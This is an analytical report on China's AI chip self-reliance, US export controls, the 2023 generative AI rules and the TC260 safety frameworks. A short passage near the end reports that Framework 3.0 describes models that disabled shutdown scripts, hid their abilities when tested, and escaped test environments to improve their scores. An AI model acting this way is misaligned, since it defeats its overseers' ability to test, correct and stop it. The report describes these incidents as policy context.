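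Xi Jinping made the best-known modern case for technological self-reliance on 19 April 2016, at a meeting on cybersecurity and the internet. He called dependence on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger, and compared a company with that dependence to a house built on someone else's foundations. He also described two camps among Chinese experts. One wanted to start again without foreign technology, and the other wanted to build on what foreigners had already done. Xi thought both went too far, and that China should import what it could use safely and develop the rest itself.

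The danger became real on 16 April 2018, when the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It relied on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened, and ZTE was back in business by July after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine. Chinese officials learned from the episode that the US government could shut down a large Chinese company within weeks, and that the president could reverse the decision as a favour.

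That September, at a state-owned machinery works in the north-east, Xi said that rising protectionism was forcing China onto the road of self-reliance, and that this was not a bad thing. In Xi's account, foreign pressure was pushing China in a direction he already favoured, which bears directly on whether the controls created the drive for self-reliance. The speeches of 2016 and the plan of 2006 suggest that he believed what he said, though any leader has reason to present a setback as a good thing.

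### The controls and the official wording

The early restrictions targeted individual companies, above all Huawei, the telecoms and chip design company that is now Nvidia's main Chinese rival. In 2020 the Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made its best chips. The administration's pressure on the Dutch company ASML also kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Since October 2022 the rules have covered all of China.

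| Date | US measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that combine high processing power with fast links to other chips; limits on chipmaking tools | Nvidia's A100 and H100 barred; Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Link speed dropped as a test; limits on processing power and density | A800 and H800 barred; Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 |
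| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more tools added | Harder for Chinese firms to make AI chips of their own |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Not enforced; mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stop; Washington reverses the decision in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales | Ten Chinese companies approved |
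| November 2026 | Licence required for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese firms begin to lose access to Nvidia chips abroad |

Most of the change in China's official wording on self-reliance came before the US chip rules of 7 October 2022, which suggests that the rules did not create the drive for it. In October 2020, a few weeks after Huawei lost its chip supplier, the Central Committee made "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in science and technology a strategic support for national development. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) identifies technological self-reliance as one of the national priorities in the Five-Year Plans that began in 2016 and 2021. In September 2022, a party commission under Xi approved measures to apply the new whole-nation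 system to core technologies. Xi's report to the party congress on 16 October 2022 promised to win the battle for those technologies, but this was probably not a response to the American rules, because drafting a congress report takes most of a year.

After 2022, Xi began to name China's opponent, and the leadership's stated goal became more specific. In March 2023 he told business delegates to an official advisory body that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China, which was unusually direct for him. In 2016 Xi had spoken of core technology in general and allowed for imports, but in 2025 the Politburo wanted a complete Chinese set of AI chips and basic software. The current Five-Year Plan goes further and calls for "extraordinary measures".

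Chan argues that American action against Huawei, followed by the rules of 2022 and 2023, accelerated an existing programme. The market figures in the testimony support that. Before 2023 Nvidia had 90 per cent or more of the Chinese market for AI chips, despite decades of official calls for self-reliance. In 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent, about half of it Huawei's. Those shares don't measure what customers preferred, because the American and Chinese governments each in turn kept Nvidia's chips out that year. Still, a Chinese company could order Nvidia's best chip in 2021, so self-reliance was mostly a disadvantage for the buyer. Once Washington could stop a delivery at any time, it was prudent to have a second supplier.

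Software developers seem to have reacted too. Jin and colleagues tracked how often developers copied public code repositories for language models to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted after 2022 towards methods that save computing power. The timing fits a response to the controls, but other causes are possible. A popular new model released in the same weeks would also increase copying, and both governments had promoted open-source AI before the chip rules.

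### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 rules. It calculated far more slowly than the chips sold in America, but it had enough fast memory to be good at inference, or running a trained model. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April, ten days before the Politburo's session on AI, and later wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

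In mid-July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. The Chinese government, which was short of computing power, had regained access to the best chip it could legally buy.

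On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", or hidden means of remote access, in its H20 chip. The regulator cited a proposal by American legislators to require location tracking in exported chips, and said that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. Ten days later a social media account linked to state television said that the H20 was not safe, advanced or environmentally friendly, and that customers were free not to buy it. The complaint about electricity consumption suggests that no real backdoor had been found.

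A named agency issued the summons publicly, but accounts of what followed are less certain because they rest on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, but Beijing published no such order.

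Nvidia's accounts offer some confirmation from a named source. The company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said that large orders had not materialised, and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. The fall shows that American permission alone was no longer enough to restore Nvidia's sales in China. It doesn't prove that Beijing ordered a boycott, because Washington had not yet settled the legal terms of the 15 per cent payment.

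Bill Bishop had expected something like this, writing in the Sinocism issue on the April session that the two countries had passed the point of no return in building separate AI systems, no matter how much the United States eased its controls. The H20 was a weak test of that prediction because Chinese officials could refuse an inferior chip without losing much, and the H200 was a better test.

### The H200 from December 2025 to November 2026

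American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, so Washington was now offering a chip between six and seven times as powerful on this measure. The H200 also had enough memory and speed to train large models, which no Chinese chip could yet match.

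Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the Nvidia chip. The Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review in January. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the chips were also subject to a 25 per cent tariff and had to enter the United States on their way from TSMC in Taiwan to China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

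*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong despite US approvals. American reluctance probably wasn't the reason, since three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

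Beijing began to ease its restrictions slightly that summer, though all the details come from unnamed sources. In July, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give Chinese processors priority for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the aim. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow, and told them they could ship processors to Hong Kong.

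James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the opening had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already cornered the market. Prices, however, suggest that Chinese buyers still wanted the H200. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters report, said that by the end of October mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval for import.

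The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. If that money had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, roughly a tenth of the unofficial price a year before. Kessler's testimony rules out large deliveries before mid-July. Either the stockpile is smaller than Reuters's sources believe, or much of the revenue appears elsewhere in Nvidia's accounts. Beijing held chips back in either case, but it sacrificed less if the stockpile was smaller.

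Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no further sales in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The day before, Washington had also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. These companies could legally rent Nvidia's newest chips in data centres abroad because the controls covered shipments of hardware, not remote use. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule against this practice, which took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an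 ultimate parent in China. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Sites linked into one network count together, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

This undercut the compromise Beijing had reached with its own companies. A firm told to keep most of its H200s outside the mainland could have used them in a Malaysian data centre, but a site of any size would now need US permission. Moving the chips to Hong Kong would not avoid the controls, since US export law treats it as part of China.

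### Shortages and the size of the gap

Chinese founders had been describing the shortage for years. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology outlet Waves that the embargo on high-end chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to less efficient model designs and training methods, and another to less efficient use of data. He also thought that many Chinese chips failed because they lacked a community of engineers around them, like the one Nvidia had in the West. Liang was speaking to a domestic audience before DeepSeek was famous abroad, and said he had no plans to raise money, so he had little to gain by exaggerating. But the fourfold estimate is his own impression, and DeepSeek's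 later models narrowed the gap in methods.

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, said on the front page of People's Daily on 10 June 2025 that Huawei's single chips were still a generation behind America's and that the Americans had exaggerated what his company could do. But he saw no need to worry, because mathematics and large clusters could make up for weaker chips. American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in London that day to discuss export controls, among other things, and the party's newspaper had chosen to print a message that the controls were bearable. Ren, who sells chips, agrees with Liang, who buys them, that Chinese hardware is worse, but he thinks this matters less.

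Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, gave more convincing evidence of the shortage when it turned customers away in July 2026. It stopped taking new subscriptions to its latest model because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Being sold out can bring a start-up publicity, but it also loses revenue. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the company's search for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe. Two weeks later, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot gave up a contract for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia because of the US rule. Moonshot evidently did not consider Huawei's chips an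 adequate substitute for the Nvidia chips it sought in either place.

Lower spending also explains part of the gap. Chan contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals.

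Domestic production is growing fast from a low base. According to Chan, Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips. The new Ascend also works better with programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes switching easier. The main bottleneck is manufacturing. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories have to pass each wafer through older ones several times, so more chips come out faulty and each good one costs more. The factories hoped to raise output from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Huawei compensates by wiring many chips together, as in its CloudMatrix 384, but this uses more electricity for the same work.

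If the Reuters figure is right, the chips waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission had more computing power than all the Ascend 950PRs, Huawei's main AI chip, that the company planned to make in 2026. This is a rough calculation. Huawei rates the 950PR at about half the H200's speed for eight-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, so a year's production of 750,000 would equal about 375,000 H200s. These are peak ratings, and real performance depends on memory and software, where Nvidia's advantage is larger.

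### Why leave permitted chips unbought?

Chinese officials let in only small batches of the chips that Washington permitted, even while their companies were paying triple prices and turning away subscribers. If officials had wanted only the strongest models as soon as possible, they would have let companies buy every permitted chip, and they could have subsidised Huawei at the same time. They must therefore have wanted something else enough to accept slower progress in AI.

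There are two objections to this conclusion. First, a government might keep foreign chips from its firms to get better models later, if it expected the foreign supply to stop and thought that domestic chipmakers would improve only with guaranteed customers. That expectation was reasonable, because within twenty months the US barred the H20, allowed it, allowed the H200 and then restricted remote access. So the episode is evidence against a sprint for the best model in 2026 or 2027, but not against a longer race. Second, firms could still use the chips abroad, at least until November, so keeping them off the mainland set firms back less than it seems to have done.

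Chinese officials might also have been bargaining, since refusing an inferior chip is a sensible way to get offered a better one. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Both sides treat chips as part of a wider negotiation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China in order to avoid a "blow up" in relations. Bargaining explains 2025 well, because the US offered the H200 after China refused the H20, but it explains 2026 less well, because a negotiator who had won a chip more than six times as powerful would normally buy it. China could have been holding out for Blackwell, but no Chinese official is on record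 as asking for it.

A genuine fear of backdoors is harder to reconcile with what Beijing allowed. If officials believed that Nvidia's chips could spy on their users, they would not have let ByteDance and Tencent install 10,000 each, and they would have had no reason to prefer that the firms run the rest abroad, where the Chinese state has less control. The worry has some basis, since bills before the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track exported chips, and it probably influenced the advice on government work. But it fails as a general explanation, and the regulator's summons looks more like a way to give a respectable public reason for a policy with other purposes.

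Protection of domestic chipmakers is the explanation that best fits the details. Officials allowed the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steered companies towards Chinese processors for inference, where weaker chips are adequate. A tariff meant to protect a young industry would make much the same distinction. The protection isn't only for Huawei, because other companies make about half of China's domestic sales. Its aim could be either future profits or security, but the timing suggests security mattered more. Beijing restricted imports during an acute shortage, even though this hurt AI companies that are themselves among the country's best hopes for growth. There was a limit to the harm it would accept, however, since it allowed imports for training, where refusal would have hurt most.

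Chinese companies and the government have differed over Nvidia's chips. The companies wanted them throughout, and some obtained H200s through intermediaries. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion in total at list prices. The size of the orders suggests that the companies thought the government might allow them. Officials may also disagree among themselves about how many chips to let in, because the internet regulator, which led the attack on the H20, is responsible for information security, while the planning commission and the industry ministry have growth targets to meet. No public record shows such a dispute, and both bodies declined to answer Reuters's questions about the chips in Hong Kong.

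## Development and security together: the 2023 rules for generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft of the country's first rules for generative AI in April 2023. The draft would have made companies responsible for the truth of everything their chatbots produced. By July the CAC had dropped that requirement, and the planning commission and five other agencies had joined it in signing the rules. The signed version also added a party formula, that the state places equal emphasis on development and security.

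### From one "hard truth" to two

In 1992 Deng Xiaoping said development was the "hard truth" (硬道理), and for the next two decades officials put economic growth first. Xi began to change that priority on 15 April 2014, when he set out his "comprehensive" or "holistic" concept of national security at the first meeting of the party's new Central National Security Commission. The published summary of his speech, *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi 2021), lists eleven kinds of security, from military and nuclear to cultural and ecological, and makes political security the "fundamental task". Greitens (2023), an American specialist on Chinese security policy, explains political security as the security of the regime, meaning the socialist system, party leadership, and the authority of the Central Committee with Xi at its core. In the same speech Xi called development the foundation of security,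 and security a precondition for development.

The party was slow to adopt the new formula. For several years it appeared only in security documents and in the security sections of broader ones, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State*. Economic planners still called development the "first priority", and Xi himself sometimes used the older growth slogans. The centre suggests the delay may show the limits of his power in his first term. The Five-Year Plan of 2021 was the first to give the formula its own section.

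In *Strengthening Security Through Development and Seeking Development Amidst Security*, the Chinese scholars Li and Wu tell the same history as steady theoretical progress and leave out the delay. They add that the party wrote the formula into its constitution in 2022, and they quote Xi telling the Politburo in early 2025 that security was "also the hard truth", which gave it the standing that Deng had reserved for development.

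The formula contains no rule for trade-offs. If security depends on development and development depends on security, an official can defend almost any decision as good for both. Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, wrote in People's Daily in December 2020 that development was the party's top priority, but also that neither goal could come at the other's expense. The Center for Strategic Translation points out that, in practice, this gave people like Chen more influence over economic planning. In July 2023 Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, used the same logic for the opposite purpose in an article on the new AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment translates its title as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

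Local officials have the hardest time balancing development and security, because they can measure growth but have no clear measure of security. Greitens expects different parts of the state to weigh the two according to their own missions. The rules that officials write under the slogan are therefore a better guide to policy than the slogan alone.

### The draft and the final text

DigiChina translated the April draft. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the July text in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

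| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | "Effective measures" to improve data in the same four respects |
| Unlawful output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop, remove, correct and report it; no deadline for retraining |
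| Review before launch | Security assessment for every public service | Security assessment only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Those in existing laws; otherwise warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Those in existing laws; otherwise warnings, correction orders and suspension |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public has no access to the service |
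| Guiding principle | State support for innovation | The same, with "equal emphasis on development and security" and "tolerant and cautious" regulation |

The change on truthfulness mattered most to developers. Under the April draft, a company broke the rules whenever its chatbot got something wrong. No company could have met that standard, because a language model produces likely text without checking whether it is true. The final text requires companies only to try hard enough to prevent errors. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a move from judging outcomes to judging conduct.

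Other concessions were smaller than they look. The fines dropped from the draft were capped at about $14,500, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu. Regulators kept the power to suspend a service, which could do real damage, and can still fine companies under the cybersecurity and data laws. The exemption for research may have been partly a clarification. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft covers research, development and use in general, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only those activities when they are intended to serve the public.

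The regulators gave up very little on politics. Both versions require content to reflect the Core Socialist Values, and both ban calls for subversion or separatism. The July list drops a vague ban on anything that may upset economic or social order, but it adds bans on content that undermines social stability, endangers national security or harms "the nation's image". Sun and Zeng note that the list also appears to bind both users and companies. A new article lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. People in China had by then been buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao. The regulators also dropped a ban on profiling users, which helped companies but hurt their customers.

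The principle of equal emphasis on development and security imposes no duties, but it gives officials grounds to be lenient with companies for the sake of development or strict for the sake of security. Several other provisions are equally open to interpretation. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the drafters may have left them vague on purpose.

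### Who pressed for the changes

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan describe unprecedented resistance to the draft. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Sun and Zeng say advice also came from Xiaomi, four companies known for facial recognition (SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk), and research institutes tied to the industry ministry. They say only that this advice appears to have influenced the revision. Neither account links any clause to a particular company.

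Other parts of the government probably influenced the final rules too. The CAC approved its revised text on 23 May, thirteen days after the consultation closed, but seven agencies issued the rules in July. The planning commission, whose main concern is growth, signed second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures on a Chinese regulation is a rough guide to influence. Singer and Sheehan infer that the party had come to see a policy based purely on control as too expensive. The economy had grown by only 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023.

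Yet the party's language was becoming more focused on security in those same months. Greitens recounts that in May 2023 Xi told the National Security Commission that the country's security situation was "complex and severe", and that the meeting called for better governance of AI. Officials softened the AI rules anyway. The formula of pursuing development and security together was consistent with both the call for better governance and the softer rules.

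By August, CAC official Luo Fengying was presenting the measures as a way to promote development, while warning about the accuracy and authenticity of AI-generated content, China Daily (2023) reported. Some of those with an interest in softer rules later helped write the details. A safety standard for generative AI that CSET translated lists Zhang Linghan among its drafters and the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI among the contributing organisations.

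### A cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan see the softening of 2023 as part of a cycle. Chinese leaders loosen control and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, then reassert ideological control when they feel strong. A strong economy also favors tighter control, since it can absorb a crackdown that a weak one can't.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
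|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI |
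| From early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Undecided when they wrote |

The first two periods only partly fit Singer and Sheehan's account. They say that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, but in 2017–2019 the economy was growing steadily while China still felt behind. Of these two factors, only the lack of confidence can explain the light regulation of those years. A simpler explanation, which they partly concede, is that the technology was new and few rules for it existed anywhere. The crackdown that followed also hit private tutoring, and confidence in Chinese AI can hardly have been the reason for that.

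The April 2023 draft is harder for the theory to explain. ChatGPT had embarrassed Chinese developers, Washington had restricted the best chips and the economy was weak, so the theory predicts loosening. Instead, the CAC wrote very strict rules. Singer and Sheehan reply that the regulator followed its established habits until others corrected it. That is plausible, but it means the cycle predicts the leadership's eventual correction better than an agency's first move.

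Events after July 2023 fit the theory better. The government put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Because the rules only took effect in mid-August 2023, the monthly rate rose less sharply, from about 14 to about 20.

Since DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, the theory's two causes have pointed in opposite directions. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening, including compulsory labels on AI-generated content from September 2025 and reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. The passport reports are weak evidence of ideological control, since the reported worry was state secrets. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. In January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect. One of its articles provides for both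 support for AI research and closer monitoring of AI's risks.

Chinese experts and institutions have continued to pair development with security. In April 2026 an expert quoted by the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based body that grew out of China's annual internet summit, said the priority was still to promote AI, as long as it made economic sense and the public accepted it. A guideline the World Internet Conference publicised in May warned of "information cocoons" and emotional dependence on AI, but also encouraged open-source development.

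Officials have added narrow controls without repeating the crackdown of 2020–2022. Under Singer and Sheehan's theory, the weak economy can explain this restraint, but DeepSeek's success could have explained a new crackdown just as easily. It is also unclear how strong the leaders felt, since in one April 2025 speech Xi both praised China's progress in AI and told officials to face its weaknesses. The cycle summarizes the 2023 turn well but is little help in predicting what comes next.

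### What officials mean by security

The "security" in the formula is *anquan*, the word that also means safety. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to establish what officials associate with it by measuring which words appear nearby. They collected official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023–2025, including laws, executive orders and strategy documents. They then moved a window of 15 words along the texts and recorded which words fell inside it together. For each pair of words they calculated a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

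NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the two words only appear together, and a score of 0 means they appear together no more often than by chance.

The closest word to *anquan* in the Chinese texts was "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225). The closest word to "safety" was "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "robustness" (0.383) in the American ones. *Anquan* also had direct links to more words than any other term in the Chinese network. Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* in Chinese policy is in practice synonymous with keeping social order. "Development" was not among its twenty closest neighbours, although the formula pairs the two. The score is higher for words that seldom appear without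 their partner, and Chinese policy texts mention development in every context, so its absence from the list isn't a sign that officials have dropped the pairing.

The Chinese sample is too small to support such a firm conclusion. Each use of a word falls in 15 successive windows, and "stability" appears in 135 of them, which implies only about nine uses. By the same arithmetic, the American result rests on a single use of "robustness". The word "stable" also doesn't always refer to society. The Interim Measures ban content that undermines social stability, but they also require companies to provide "safe, stable, and sustained services", which is about keeping a product running. Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a bridge between technical and political vocabulary, but on their own measure of how often a word connects others, it scores 0.051, compared with 0.286 for "algorithm".

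A larger sample would fix some of these problems, but word networks still couldn't show whether officials regularly write about security and stability together out of conviction, out of habit or because a superior used the phrase first. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that enforcement may differ from the texts.

The thresholds in the Interim Measures are better evidence of what regulators feared, because they determine which developers have which obligations. A laboratory that builds the country's most powerful model for its own use is exempt, while a much weaker chatbot needs a security assessment if it is open to the public and could shape opinion or mobilise people. These thresholds make sense if regulators mainly feared political speech that reaches a large audience. If they had mainly feared dangerous capabilities, they would have set the thresholds by capability. Singer and Sheehan suggest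 a related reason for the relaxed enforcement that followed: a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Tiananmen threatens the party less than a viral post does.

The exemption is also evidence against ideology as the main motive. Officials who valued doctrine for its own sake would presumably require it in researchers' models too. Because officials enforce it only in services offered to the public, they seem to be protecting party rule more than the doctrine itself.

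In the 2023 rules, security meant political stability and control of content at least as much as protection from dangerous AI. The measures also cover privacy, copyright, discrimination and children's dependence on chatbots, so "security" was not purely political. The CAC specialises in online content, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a 2023 study of how Chinese AI rules are made, so any rule it led would probably have emphasised content. But six other agencies signed this one, and Xi had made political security the fundamental task nine years earlier. Chinese officials and experts addressed the more severe dangers, such as losing control of an AI system, mostly in separate frameworks from 2024 on.

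## Official interest in severe AI risks: the safety frameworks of 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the Central Committee ordered China's officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The order is one clause in the long decision of the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the committee devoted mostly to economic reform. It comes in a paragraph on public hazards, after disaster relief, food and medicine, and biosecurity. Generative AI appears separately, in a passage on culture and the internet. The leaders were therefore probably concerned about more than chatbots criticising the party, but the clause does not specify any dangers.

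The job of identifying AI's dangers went mostly to TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which the internet regulator (the CAC) supervises. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

| Document | Whom it binds | Severe risks it names |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Officials, who must create a system of oversight | None |
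| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Nobody | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of human control |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Government agencies | "AI security" incidents, without detail |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Nobody | The same as 1.0 in more depth, plus misuse of open models |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | Nobody | Mainly cyberattacks, tampering and backdoors |
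| Cybersecurity Law revision, October 2025 | The state, which must monitor and assess AI risks | None |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Nobody | Also deception of testers, self-improvement and cyberattacks that AI starts by itself |

### From a future danger to reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) described loss of control as a possible future risk if AI systems learned to acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power over people. A year later, the committee expanded on weapons risks, warning that terrorists could use AI to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It wanted developers to keep such material out of their training data. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training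 takes in knowledge with military uses. The committee proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to address loss of control. It proposed little beyond stronger assessment to address flaws that spread from open models.

By the time of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 could cite actual incidents. A box in the framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that hid their abilities once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control. The committee also wants research into shared rules for "catastrophic risks", but in the same paragraph it makes innovation the first priority.

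The national emergency plan of February 2025 carries more legal weight but is much less specific. It lists AI security among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. But network data security is on the list too, so the drafters may have had a very large hack in mind. TC260's emergency guidelines, which sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, support this more modest reading, since the examples the paper gives from them are cyberattacks, tampering with models and backdoors.

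The revised Cybersecurity Law is binding too, but its article on AI mostly describes what the state will do and gives developers no specific new duties. In early 2026, two groups of legal scholars that have long been drafting proposals for a general AI law called for rules on extreme risks, including loss of control. The consultancy Concordia AI says in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that such a law is now more likely to cover these risks, if the government ever passes one.

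The frameworks are not binding, but they can still matter to companies that need their regulator's goodwill. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told a Chinese interviewer that regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a ruler to measure companies against, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). The frameworks also lead to technical standards. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

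### The association, the companies and the laboratories

In February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched what they describe as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment gives its Chinese name as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, or "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name reverses the Chinese order by putting safety before development, which suggests that the founders chose it with foreign partners in mind.

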